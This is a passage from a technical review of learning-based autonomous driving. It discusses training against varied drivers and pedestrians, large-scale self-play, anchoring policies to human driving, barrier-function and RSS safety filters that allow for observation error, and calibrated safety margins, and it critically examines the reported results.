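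*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured the benefit of training against a changing opponent in robot air hockey. An agent that trained only against one scripted opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost by 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent that had also trained against itself. The near-perfect score against the familiar opponent did not reveal this weakness. Air hockey players want each other to lose, which is rarely true of drivers, so the result supports training with varied drivers more than training with hostile ones.

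### Working out what kind of driver is nearby

A policy that treats all drivers alike has to compromise between the patient and the aggressive. It could do better by estimating D's type from D's recent motion and acting accordingly. If there are a few types k, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each after t readings m:

$$P(k \mid m_1,\dots,m_t) \;\propto\; P(k)\prod_{j=1}^{t} p(m_j \mid k)$$

In the car-following scene from the previous section, the normal driver brakes at 1.0 m/s² and the aggressive one accelerates at 0.5 m/s². Suppose readings scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s². If A initially assigns both types equal probability and then measures braking of 1.0 m/s², the probability that D is normal rises to 62%. Four such readings raise it to 88%.

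That calculation assumes the readings are independent, but four readings within half a second are not, because a driver who is distracted at one is probably still distracted at the next. Together they may provide little more information than one reading. The type is also less stable than the formula assumes, since Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that preferred headway varied more within a drive than between people. An error in A's measurement of D's speed would also shift every reading the same way.

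Many learned policies do not use explicit driver types. The simulator still draws a type for each driver, but the policy receives the last few seconds of each neighbour's motion instead of the type. Training rewards the policy for acting differently after different histories, and the critic can receive the true type as an extra input.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, present DIACC, a method that treats automated and human-driven neighbours differently. The network receives the latest decisions and movements of other automated cars, but only the past trajectories of human-driven ones. DIACC also gives the critic a map of how all the vehicles interact, and focuses training increasingly on the cars that are doing worst.

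They trained it on a 1.3 km road where lanes end, with ten automated and 15 human-driven cars. Of the human drivers, 20% were aggressive, 60% normal and 20% cautious. For the tests, they moved the lane closures and changed these shares. The table gives the rate of safety-critical events, such as collisions, emergency braking and dangerously short gaps, in tests where the road lost half its capacity.

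| Traffic in the test | All human-driven | Rule-based cooperative cars | DIACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cars, 40% of drivers cautious | 8.8% | – | 4.0% |
| 25 cars, 40% of drivers aggressive | 9.2% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| 30 cars, fewer of them automated | 20.0% | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| 40 cars, fewer still automated | 19.0% | 16.0% | 8.8% |

On an easier road that lost only a quarter of its capacity, DIACC had no safety-critical events in any test. When the share of aggressive drivers was doubled on the harder road, DIACC was barely safer than all-human traffic and less safe than simple rules, although it kept traffic moving faster than either.

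These drivers were scripted too. The test changed the number of drivers of each style but added no new styles. The main test results don't include a plain MAPPO team, so the evidence that reading trajectories helps comes mostly from the training curves, where reading them lowered the collision rate.

### Pedestrians who may step into the road

The simulated people around the car can also learn while it trains. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained one automated car together with 12 simulated pedestrians on a small town map.

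1. Each pedestrian receives a random tendency to jaywalk, between 0 and 1, which the car cannot observe.
2. A route planner guides the pedestrians, and a policy that they all share decides whether each one goes or waits.
3. When a pedestrian goes, a random draw decides whether to use the crosswalk. The chance of jaywalking is a quarter of the pedestrian's tendency.
4. A shared critic, which does have access to the tendencies, judges the results, and PPO updates both the car and the pedestrians.

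The researchers also trained a car alone among scripted pedestrians who never wait, then tested both cars with both kinds of pedestrian for 500 episodes each.

| Car | Pedestrians in the test | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | Never wait | 65% | 20% |
| Trained alone | Trained with the other car | 65% | 16% |
| Trained with pedestrians | Never wait | 76% | 16% |
| Trained with pedestrians | Its own training partners | 78% | 14% |

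The jointly trained car did better even among the pedestrians that the other car had trained with, which is encouraging evidence of transfer. But the main improvement, from 20% to 14%, came partly from the better car and partly from pedestrians who had learned to wait when the car approached fast, because training gave them a small bonus for it. Real pedestrians may not wait. The difference of two percentage points between the last two rows is ten episodes, so it could be chance.

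Jaywalking accounted for 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, so a jaywalking crossing was about eleven times as likely to end in a collision as one at a crosswalk. The car averaged 8.1 m/s within 3 m of a jaywalker, compared with 5.4 m/s near people on a crosswalk. Aryan and colleagues interpret the higher speed as a sign that the car had not anticipated the jaywalkers. However, in another experiment, removing jaywalking entirely reduced collisions only from 16% to 15%, far less than the 62% figure would suggest. The same pedestrians may have been nearly as exposed when they crossed elsewhere. Collisions rose to 18% when 30% of crossings were jaywalking and to 28% when half were.

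Researchers can also randomise the pedestrian's own training. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) trains a pedestrian on varied roads among different vehicles, with target speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. The pedestrian does not respond to traffic lights, which are outside the model's scope.

### 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

Self-play needs no separate driver model, because the other road users are copies of the policy being trained and improve along with it. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play on an unusually large scale, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW.

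1. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once on altered versions of eight maps, each with up to 150 road users.
2. Every road user receives a random destination, size and set of reward weights. Lengths range from 0.8 to 7 m, which covers everything from a pedestrian to a small lorry. The weight on avoiding collisions ranges from 0 to 3, so some drivers hardly mind crashing, and others care little about red lights or the direction of traffic.
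3. One network controls them all. For each road user, its input includes that road user's own weights but not the weights or destinations of others.
4. Up to 5% of road users sometimes fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. Training leaves out their experience, so the policy learns to cope with such drivers without learning to drive like them.
5. PPO updates the network, skipping the roughly 80% of steps in which the outcome was close to what the critic expected.

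A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the reported price of less than $5 per million kilometres, that costs under $8,000.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three benchmarks without any further training.

| Benchmark | Other vehicles in the test | Best earlier score | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
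| CARLA | Rule-based cars and staged hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | IDM cars following lane centres | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | IDM cars following recorded human paths | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The policy had never trained on human driving, while several competing policies had trained on data from the benchmark itself. It also handled hidden vehicles and missing traffic-light states in nuPlan and Waymax, which derive their scenes from real sensor data. During training, noise had been added to the car's own state and parts of the map had been hidden.

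In Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a scripted car swerved into the policy's car or the scene started with a collision. Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers also devised the one in the table. Neither choice looks unreasonable, but in both cases the developers were judging their own system.

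Although the paper describes these tests as driving "amidst human drivers", a formula decided when the other cars sped up and braked. Real traffic supplied the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths. None of the three benchmarks simulated a driver hesitating, waving the policy's car through or changing their mind.

The paper's best-known figure, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from a test in which every vehicle was a copy of the policy with its weights set for caution. This is strong evidence that the copies coordinate well with each other, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how the policy would drive around people.

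### Conventions that people do not share

Policies that train together can develop conventions that work among themselves but fail with other drivers. For example, driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right if everyone does the same. If policies are rewarded for reaching a destination safely, self-play may settle on whichever convention happens to emerge first. The return is equally high under either, so it can't be used to detect a mismatch with human drivers.

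Merging could produce less obvious conventions. Suppose A and C learn in training that a slight drop in C's speed means "go now", and A then moves into a 6 m gap. This saves time and always works among copies. On the road, D lifts off the accelerator to look for an exit, and A moves over even though D's slight drop in speed was not a signal.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* describes earlier evidence of this problem. Self-play agents in the card game Hanabi, the board game Diplomacy and simplified traffic games developed conventions that transferred poorly to human partners. Driving requires constant cooperation, unlike two-player games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The problem hardly arises in those games because a strong strategy needs no cooperation from the opponent.

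The variety of drivers in GIGAFLOW is a partial answer. Because any neighbour might be reckless or inattentive, the policy can't safely rely on others to follow a convention. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues explicitly aimed for a defensive driver that stays safe without others' cooperation. Their reward also has terms for several human conventions, including keeping to the lane, driving in the right direction and stopping at red lights, so self-play did not have to discover these.

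A policy that drives defensively can still surprise other drivers. A driver behind the policy's car may expect it to take a gap that any person would take, and brake too late when it doesn't. The GIGAFLOW policy rarely collided, but it often drove at speeds that people would not have chosen. On the 2023 version of the Waymo realism test, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving. Its score for speed alone was 0.26, compared with 0.56 for the recordings.

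The risk is probably greater for coordinated teams than for GIGAFLOW's drivers, each of which was trained on its own reward. A private signal is more useful to cars that share a reward. Randomising the human drivers does not remove this risk, because A and C are still copies of the same network in every episode.

### Holding self-play close to human driving

Developers can reduce the mismatch by penalising a self-play policy for driving too differently from people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* does this in two stages.

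1. A network learns to imitate a small sample of recorded driving. This network, the *anchor* τ, then stays fixed.
2. A new policy π learns by self-play with a very simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A penalty keeps it near the anchor:

$$L(\theta) = L_{PPO}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_o\big[D_{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\big]$$

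The penalty is large when the policy almost never does something that people often do. If the anchor yields 70% of the time in some situation, the penalty is 0.02 when the policy yields 60% of the time and 2.6 when it yields 1% of the time. Training calculates the penalty in the situations that the policy's own driving leads to, which avoids part of the weakness of plain imitation. The anchor may still be unreliable in situations very different from those in its recordings.

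The idea predates the 2026 study. In the board game Diplomacy, a similar anchor produced agents that coordinated better with human partners. Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied it to driving in 2024, but a slow simulator limited them to 140 million steps. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the policy for resembling a large model of human driving trained on the full Waymo dataset. The 2026 study uses far less human data and 20 billion steps of self-play, which take 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

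The table shows results on 10,000 recorded scenes not used in training. The policy controlled one car, and everyone else repeated their recorded movements.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
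| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Anchoring policies to half an hour of human driving reduced at-fault collisions by two-thirds. Anchored policies took 6.4 seconds on average to finish an episode, compared with 3.8 seconds for unanchored policies, which often sped through narrow gaps. The anchored policies also left more room and yielded more at junctions. Only 2% of the anchored policy's at-fault collisions were severe, with a change in speed of more than 15 mph (about 24 km/h), compared with 23% of the unanchored policy's.

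Judging by collisions alone overstates the gain in overall safety, because anchored cars left the road about twice as often as unanchored ones. The comparison is also weak evidence about GIGAFLOW, because the unanchored policy here was trained without GIGAFLOW's detailed reward and randomised drivers.

Testing in recorded traffic favours anchored policies because the other cars drive exactly as they did around the original human driver. They may hit a car that arrives earlier than that driver did, where a real person would often have braked. The unanchored policy was typically 13.3 m ahead of or behind the human's position along the road, compared with 5.6 m for the anchored one. Some of the reduction in collisions may therefore come from staying near the space the recorded cars left for the human, rather than from responding better to other drivers.

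In the same study, policies trained directly against recorded traffic had an at-fault rate of 0.2 to 0.3% in that traffic, lower than any policy in the table. Their rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2% when the other cars were driven by copies of the policy, which could react. Avoiding recorded cars evidently takes different skills from negotiating with cars that react. The anchored policies' at-fault rate also rose, to between 2.1 and 2.8%, on the 200 hardest interactive scenes, although some of those collisions were probably unavoidable.

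None of these driving and pedestrian studies tested policies with live people, so none directly measures whether a policy's conventions match people's. A driving simulator with human participants could measure this for a few encounters. A simpler check is to train two policies separately from different random starting points, then put them on the same road. If each drives well among its own copies but they collide with each other, at least one depends on a convention shared only with its copies. Passing this check would be weaker evidence than failing it, because two policies trained with the same reward and simulator may learn the same habits, which could still surprise a human driver.

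## Safety filters that allow for observation error and human surprises

Even a policy trained on varied situations can choose a dangerous action when a driver or an observation is unlike anything in its training. A *safety filter* is a separate controller that checks each proposed action before the car carries it out, and changes the action if it would break a safety condition. The check does not depend on how good the policy is. But the filter usually uses the same observations as the policy, so it must allow for errors in them.

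### A filter that keeps a following distance

Many filters use a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function h that is non-negative when the situation is safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built one for a car following another. The gap D must be at least the distance the car covers in τ seconds at its own speed v:

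$$h = D - \tau v \ge 0$$

The gap changes at a rate of v_L − v, where v_L is the leader's speed, and the car's own speed changes at a rate equal to its acceleration a. So h changes at a rate of v_L − v − τa. The filter lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

$$v_L - v - \tau a \ge -\kappa h \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad a \le \frac{v_L - v + \kappa\,(D - \tau v)}{\tau}$$

Here κ sets how quickly the car may use up its margin. Some earlier barrier methods did not let h fall at all, which would make a car brake for a slower leader no matter how far ahead it was.

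Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and observes a leader 20 m ahead at 8 m/s. With τ = 1.5 s and κ = 0.5 per second, h is 5 m and the limit is

$$a \le \frac{8 - 10 + 0.5 \times 5}{1.5} \approx +0.33 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The filter reduces a commanded acceleration of 1 m/s² to 0.33 m/s² and leaves braking commands unchanged.

Now suppose the observed gap may be wrong by up to 3 m and the leader's speed by up to 1 m/s. The most dangerous possibility is a gap of 17 m and a leader at 7 m/s, which gives

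$$a \le \frac{7 - 10 + 0.5 \times (17 - 15)}{1.5} \approx -1.33 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The car must now brake on the same observation that previously let it accelerate gently. In general, errors of up to ε_D in the gap and ε_v in the leader's speed lower the limit by (ε_v + κε_D)/τ.

This allowance takes up road space even when the observations are right. If both cars travel at 10 m/s, the follower can hold its speed at an observed gap of 15 m without the allowance, but needs 20 m with it. For cars 5 m long, the larger gap reduces a lane's flow from 1,800 to 1,440 cars an hour.

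### What the guarantee depends on

If h starts at zero or above and the condition holds at every moment, h never becomes negative, so the car never hits the car ahead. Ames and colleagues prove that h stays at zero or above for barrier functions in general, but the proof applies to a real car only under several assumptions.

**The error bound must hold.** In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) guarantee safety with imperfect measurements, and they tested their method on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. Their guarantee needs a known bound on the error, but a bound can stop holding over time. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that tracks its movement with a camera and inertial sensors, whose position error grows until the next satellite fix. According to *Safety Under State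 Uncertainty* (2025), most modified barrier methods don't allow for such error because they assume that the true state is available.

**The vehicle model must be right.** The example assumes that the car accelerates exactly as the filter commands. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) considers a filter that uses the wrong road slope. The car then stays within a slightly larger set of states than intended. With a headway of 1.8 s and κ = 0.5, a slope error of two percentage points can make the gap only about 0.7 m shorter than intended.

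**The filter works only if the leader's braking stays within limits.** When h is zero, the following car must brake at the closing speed divided by τ. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², a follower that can also brake at 8 m/s² can always meet this requirement. If wet tyres limit the follower to 4 m/s², the required braking exceeds that limit after about one second.

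**A permitted action must exist.** In the first simulation by Ames and colleagues, the filter exceeded normal comfort limits on acceleration and braking because it did not include them. They fixed this by adding a second barrier that accounts for the braking limits of both cars, so the controlled car starts to slow down while gentle braking is still enough.

A human driver who cuts in can make h negative at once, and no filter in the following car can prevent that. The same inequality then makes the car restore the gap. Human drivers who cut in ahead of Waymo cars left a median gap of about 7.6 m. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, that gap makes h equal to −7.4 m, and the filter brakes at about 2.5 m/s². But the guarantee does not apply until the gap is safe again, so a driver who cuts in and then brakes hard may still cause a crash.

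### A learned planner above a robust filter

Safe-RMM, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested with random and persistent errors, combines a filter of this kind with multi-agent learning.

1. Each automated car's policy picks a high-level action, such as changing lane to the left or keeping its lane at one of several throttle settings.
2. A path planner turns this action into a target path and speed.
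3. A *model predictive controller* calculates a short sequence of accelerations and steering angles that follows the target closely. It is meant to carry out only the start of the sequence before recalculating.
4. Barrier conditions restrict that calculation. They keep other vehicles outside an ellipse around the car that grows with its speed, and they must hold for every error within the bound.

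The conditions cover the car directly ahead, cars in the lane the controlled car is entering, and cars arriving from a merging lane. The policy trains with accurate observations and with the controller in place. Its reward includes a penalty whenever the controller finds no permitted action, so it can learn to avoid such situations. It also has the worst-case critic described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues tested two scenes in the CARLA simulator. At an intersection, three automated cars crossed while two human-driven cars ran a red light at about 10 m/s. On a highway, three automated cars came up behind three human-driven ones, one of which stopped and started. The comparison included:

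- Safe-MM, the same system trained without the worst-case critic,
- a learned policy with a simpler controller and a barrier-based safety shield,
- the same kind of policy with no shield,
- a rule-based planner with a robust predictive controller (intersection only).

Each entry in the table gives the number of collisions in 50 episodes, followed by an efficiency score based on speed and progress toward the destination.

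| Method | No error | Random error | Some cars misplaced throughout | All cars misplaced for a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intersection* | | | | |
| Safe-RMM | 0; 162.9 | 0; 161.4 | 0; 162.2 | 0; 161.8 |
| Safe-MM | 0; 157.9 | 0; 155.7 | 0; 155.9 | 0; 155.7 |
| Learned, simple shield | 3; 65.7 | 2; 60.6 | 0; 66.2 | 2; 67.7 |
| Learned, no shield | 33; 148.4 | 41; 149.1 | 36; 145.9 | 30; 139.0 |
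| Rule-based, robust controller | 2; 120.9 | 1; 113.9 | 3; 105.5 | 2; 112.3 |
| *Highway* | | | | |
| Safe-RMM | 0; 162.0 | 0; 169.4 | 0; 166.4 | 0; 161.8 |
| Safe-MM | 0; 161.3 | 0; 168.7 | 0; 168.7 | 0; 163.0 |
| Learned, simple shield | 0; 56.8 | 2; 55.8 | 1; 60.7 | 2; 58.4 |
| Learned, no shield | 35; 74.1 | 34; 74.5 | 38; 73.8 | 38; 74.5 |

Safe-MM had no collisions either, so the safety comes from the filter and its controller, not from robust training. Robust training improved efficiency by about 4% at the intersection but made no consistent difference on the highway, where two scores were slightly higher and two slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that preparing for the worst case helps at the intersection because small errors there can reverse the right decision about whether to go first or yield. On the highway, the same caution can make a car pass up harmless opportunities.

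The zero crash counts are weaker evidence of robustness to observation errors than they appear. The policy without a shield crashed about as often with accurate observations as with wrong ones, so most of its crashes had some other cause. The experiment also did not test Safe-RMM with ordinary barriers instead of robust ones, so it does not show what the error allowance adds. The rule-based planner crashed eight times in 200 episodes despite its robust controller, including twice with no observation error. A robust controller alone evidently does not guarantee safety, and Safe-RMM's success seems to depend partly on a planner that avoids dangerous situations.

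Fifty episodes per setting is also a small sample. A system that crashed in 6% of episodes would still complete 50 without a collision about one time in twenty. If the true collision rate was the same in all eight settings, the 400 collision-free episodes lower its plausible maximum to about 0.75%. That figure applies only to scripted drivers, who ran the light or stopped and started as programmed and did not negotiate with anyone.

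### What a reasonable driver might do

Every safety filter must assume some limit on what other drivers will do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) states these limits explicitly in a model called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). The paper notes that absolute safety is impossible, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS is therefore meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash as long as others behave within reasonable bounds.

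For a car behind another, the worst reasonable case is that the leader brakes as hard as the model allows while the follower is still accelerating. The follower reacts after ρ seconds and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The safe gap is

$$d_{min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a_{acc}\rho)^2}{2\,b_{min}} - \frac{v_L^2}{2\,b_{max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the follower's stopping distance and the last is the leader's. Take the earlier scene, at 10 and 8 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and a leader that brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safe gap is 16.4 m, so an observed gap of 20 m is enough.

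RSS has no term for observation error. The 2017 paper handles sensing separately, by having at least two independent systems detect every object. A developer can add an allowance for error to RSS, as with a barrier function. With errors of up to 3 m and 1 m/s, a measured gap of 20 m may really be only 17 m, and the safe gap rises to 17.3 m, so the car has to respond.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the model, defines each rule as a condition that a car can check instantly, paired with a "proper response". If the condition holds, carrying out the response from that moment must prevent a collision. Here the response is to brake at 4 m/s² or more once the response time has passed. The car therefore always has a permitted action as long as the assumptions are true.

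Choosing the assumptions is harder than proving the result. If the leader might stop instantly, the safe gap in the example grows from 16.4 to 20.4 m, and the 2017 paper says that such caution would stop traffic from flowing normally. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) stresses how much road conditions vary, from a dry, flat road to an icy hill. If the follower might be on ice and brake at only 1 m/s², while the leader can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap is about 62 m, and few people would want a car that always kept that distance. The 2017 paper proposes that regulators set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads, and *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the balance between safety and usefulness as culturally sensitive. But if the values change with the weather, the car has to detect ice, which is another observation it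 can get wrong.

#### Conflicts between neighbours

A car with several neighbours has to satisfy a rule for each of them at once. The RSS rule for following another car avoids conflicts because each vehicle ahead sets only an upper limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. The 2017 paper notes that this would fail if cars also had to speed up to escape a driver closing in from behind. A car with a braking leader and a tailgater would then have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

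*Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) adds a safety mask to a policy trained against perturbed observations. The mask uses RSS distances to identify unsafe actions and sets their probability to zero. It blocks acceleration when the car ahead is too close and deceleration when the car behind is too close. When both cars are too close, the policy can only hold its current state or change lanes, even if the car ahead is braking.

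That flaw did not show in their tests. The car had no collisions in simulated motorway traffic at three densities, with and without attacks on the observations. It also completed every merge in an on-ramp test it had not trained for. But the surrounding cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which rarely produces dangerous tailgating. The researchers also ran the policy on a small real vehicle, in a space 8 m square with no obstacles. They leave theoretical guarantees of safety to future work.

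### Margins calibrated on recorded encounters

Instead of assuming a limit on human behaviour, developers can measure how wrong their predictions usually are. *Conformal prediction* turns those measurements into a safety margin:

1. Record K encounters, and have a trained network predict the other vehicle's path in each.
2. Note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each encounter.
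3. Sort these K errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a permitted failure rate of ε, take the error at position (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the margin.

With 250 encounters and ε = 10%, the margin is the 226th smallest error. If that error is 2.4 m, the planner stays at least 2.4 m from every predicted position. In a new encounter of the same kind, the error has at least a 90% probability of staying within the margin. This holds even if the network predicts badly, but the margin is then wider.

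The guarantee is an average over all encounters, so it may not hold for a dangerous minority of drivers. If 10% of drivers are aggressive, a margin that holds in 90% of encounters could fail with every one of them. Guaranteeing a low failure rate also takes a lot of data, with at least 99 encounters needed for a rate of 1% and almost a million for a rate of one in a million.

The more basic difficulty is that new encounters have to resemble the recorded ones, but the margin itself can change them. A car that keeps a wider margin drives differently, and other drivers respond. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) tested this with simulated vehicles that crossed each other's paths. Only one vehicle used the margins in the two-vehicle test, while all of them did in the three-vehicle test. The target failure rates were 15% and 10%.

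| Vehicles and margin | Collisions | Predictions outside the margin | Reached goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Two, calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two, recalibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two, recalibrated and predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three, no margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three, calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
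| Three, recalibrated repeatedly | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, recalibrated and predictor retrained | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating only once gave margins that were too wide with two vehicles, where some runs ended in deadlock, and far too narrow with three. Binny and Dixit therefore apply the new margins, record new encounters, recalculate, and repeat until the margins stop changing. They prove that this process converges if a change in the margins causes a small enough change in everyone's behaviour. Retraining the predictor in each round worked best.

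Without retraining, the three-vehicle margins began to change again when the researchers ran more rounds, so the process had not settled. The measured failure rates are also a lenient test of the guarantee, which covers the largest error in a whole encounter. The table counts individual predictions, and most of these should be well inside the margin. The 11.0% failure rate therefore misses the 10% target by more than the one-point difference suggests.

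The other vehicles ran planning programs that react more consistently than human drivers. A fleet could keep recalibrating as drivers' habits change, but during the first rounds of recalibration it would be driving around real people with safety margins known to be unreliable.

### Changing the observation instead of the action

A filter can also make the policy's observation more pessimistic instead of changing its action. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compared the two designs in the delivery-drone simulation described earlier. The policy had learned with accurate observations to keep the drones at least 100 m apart. An adversary shifted observed positions by up to 60 m along each axis and observed speeds by up to 2 m/s, making neighbours seem further away and closing speeds lower.

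Both filters started by estimating the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the observation. The action filter checked which of the three possible speed commands satisfied a barrier condition in that situation. From those that did, it chose the one closest to the policy's choice. The observation filter instead passed the dangerous situation to the policy, which then chose the command.

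The action filter gave no measurable benefit. The observation filter, set for 70% of the maximum error, reduced the average number of near-collisions per episode from 0.24 to 0.02. With the full error, which was more than the filter allowed for, the number still fell from 0.67 to 0.08. But with accurate positioning, it rose from 0.02 to 0.08. The rise was from two near-collisions to eight in 100 episodes, so chance may explain part of it, but false alarms clearly do some harm.

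The correction itself may cause part of that drawback. As printed, the formula moves each drone 42 m toward the other along each axis, however close they already are. Two drones 10 m apart along one axis would appear to have swapped sides and to be 74 m apart, making them look safer than they are.

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference between the filters to their time horizons. The barrier condition covers one second, while the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and the filter's corrections interrupted those manoeuvres. When Zongo and Wei gave closing speed the most weight in the barrier, the action filter did worse than no filter.

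Differences between the two systems could explain why controlling the actions worked so much better in Safe-RMM, where it prevented nearly all collisions. Safe-RMM's driving policy crashed in most episodes without the controller, whereas the drone policy had only 0.02 near-collisions per episode when its observations were accurate, so a crude filter was more likely to disrupt it than improve it. Safe-RMM's controller also plans several steps ahead and can choose any acceleration within its limits, and its policy trained with the controller in place. It is much harder to improve a capable policy with a hand-designed filter added after training.

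The observation filter lacks the mathematical guarantee because safety depends on how the policy responds to the changed observation. Zongo and Wei accept that a regulator who requires proof might therefore prefer the action filter. The observation filter would also do little for a policy that had never learned to brake for a close neighbour.

### Too much caution, and no safe action

Allowing for every possible error can leave a car unable to choose which way to steer. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes a robot heading straight for an obstacle. If the robot's position is uncertain, the obstacle may be slightly to its left or right. Steering left is correct if the obstacle is on the right but wrong if it is on the left, so a filter that requires one action to suit both cases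 may let the robot do little except slow down.

The same problem arises in a merge. Suppose it is unclear whether car A is just ahead of the human-driven car D or just behind it. Speeding up is safe in the first case and braking in the second. A filter that requires one action to be safe in both cases may hold A on the ramp until the ramp ends. Safe-RMM's barrier conditions impose this requirement, although its policy can learn to avoid such positions.

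Rober and colleagues propose a compromise filter that uses the worst case for how the situation will develop by itself but the best estimate for the effect of steering or accelerating. The guarantee can fail only if that effect differs between the estimated and true positions, and the filter can check for this after choosing an action. In the car-following example, the two approaches give the same limit because accelerating reduces h at the same rate whatever the gap is. They also trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation and to relax the margin where simulated runs had room to spare. This version is faster and less cautious but has no guarantee.

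The table gives results for a simulated quadrotor drone flying past an obstacle 0.25 m in radius, with 1,000 flights at each error level.

| Filter | Collisions, error level 0.1 | Collisions, error level 0.3 | Ran out of time (0.1; 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0%; 0% |
| Fixed extra margin, small | 0% | 15.5% | 0%; 0% |
| Fixed extra margin, large | 0% | 3.8% | 0%; 0% |
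| Margin adjusted during flight | 0% | 15.7% | 0%; 0% |
| One action safe for every position | 0% | 0% | 3.0%; 2.0% |
| Compromise | 0% | 0% | 0%; 0% |
| Compromise, learned version | 0% | 0% | 0%; 0% |

The strict filter took 45 milliseconds per decision on the drone, compared with 2.3 for the compromise and 0.6 for the learned version. Rober and colleagues also tested the learned version on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18% and had an added sideways error of 15 cm. With the learned version, the robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials, while an ordinary barrier led to three collisions in ten trials. The obstacles never moved, so neither experiment tested responses to surprises from other road users.

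Better observations reduce caution more directly. If we used the average errors from the merging study by Shi and colleagues as the error bounds in the car-following example, the filter would require braking at 5.0 m/s² before fault correction and 1.8 m/s² after it. However, many individual errors are larger than the average, and a filter needs a maximum error, which learned detectors do not usually provide.

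Sometimes no permitted action exists, for example because the filter intervenes too late. With κ = 2 instead of 0.5, the limit in the example without errors rises from 0.33 to 5.3 m/s², so the filter does not intervene yet and has to brake harder later. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) simulates cruise control behind a slowing leader and finds that whether a permitted action exists depends heavily on settings like κ. In its simulation, adjusting these settings during the drive ensured that there was always a permitted action.

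No filter setting can prevent a collision if a driver pulls out so close that even full braking is too late. The filter then needs a fallback, such as the drone filter's rule of choosing the command that violates the condition least. For a car, that will usually mean braking as hard as possible, which reduces the impact speed but may surprise the driver behind.

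## What tests on public roads have shown

Researchers have tried most of the training methods and safety filters above only in simulators or on small robots. The closest thing to a road test of one learned policy in many cars took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The CIRCLES consortium, led by researchers at several American universities, put about 100 cars into morning commuter traffic to smooth out stop-and-go waves and save fuel.

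### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Hired drivers steered, and the automation controlled only speed. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole system. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controller that ran on 97 of the cars.

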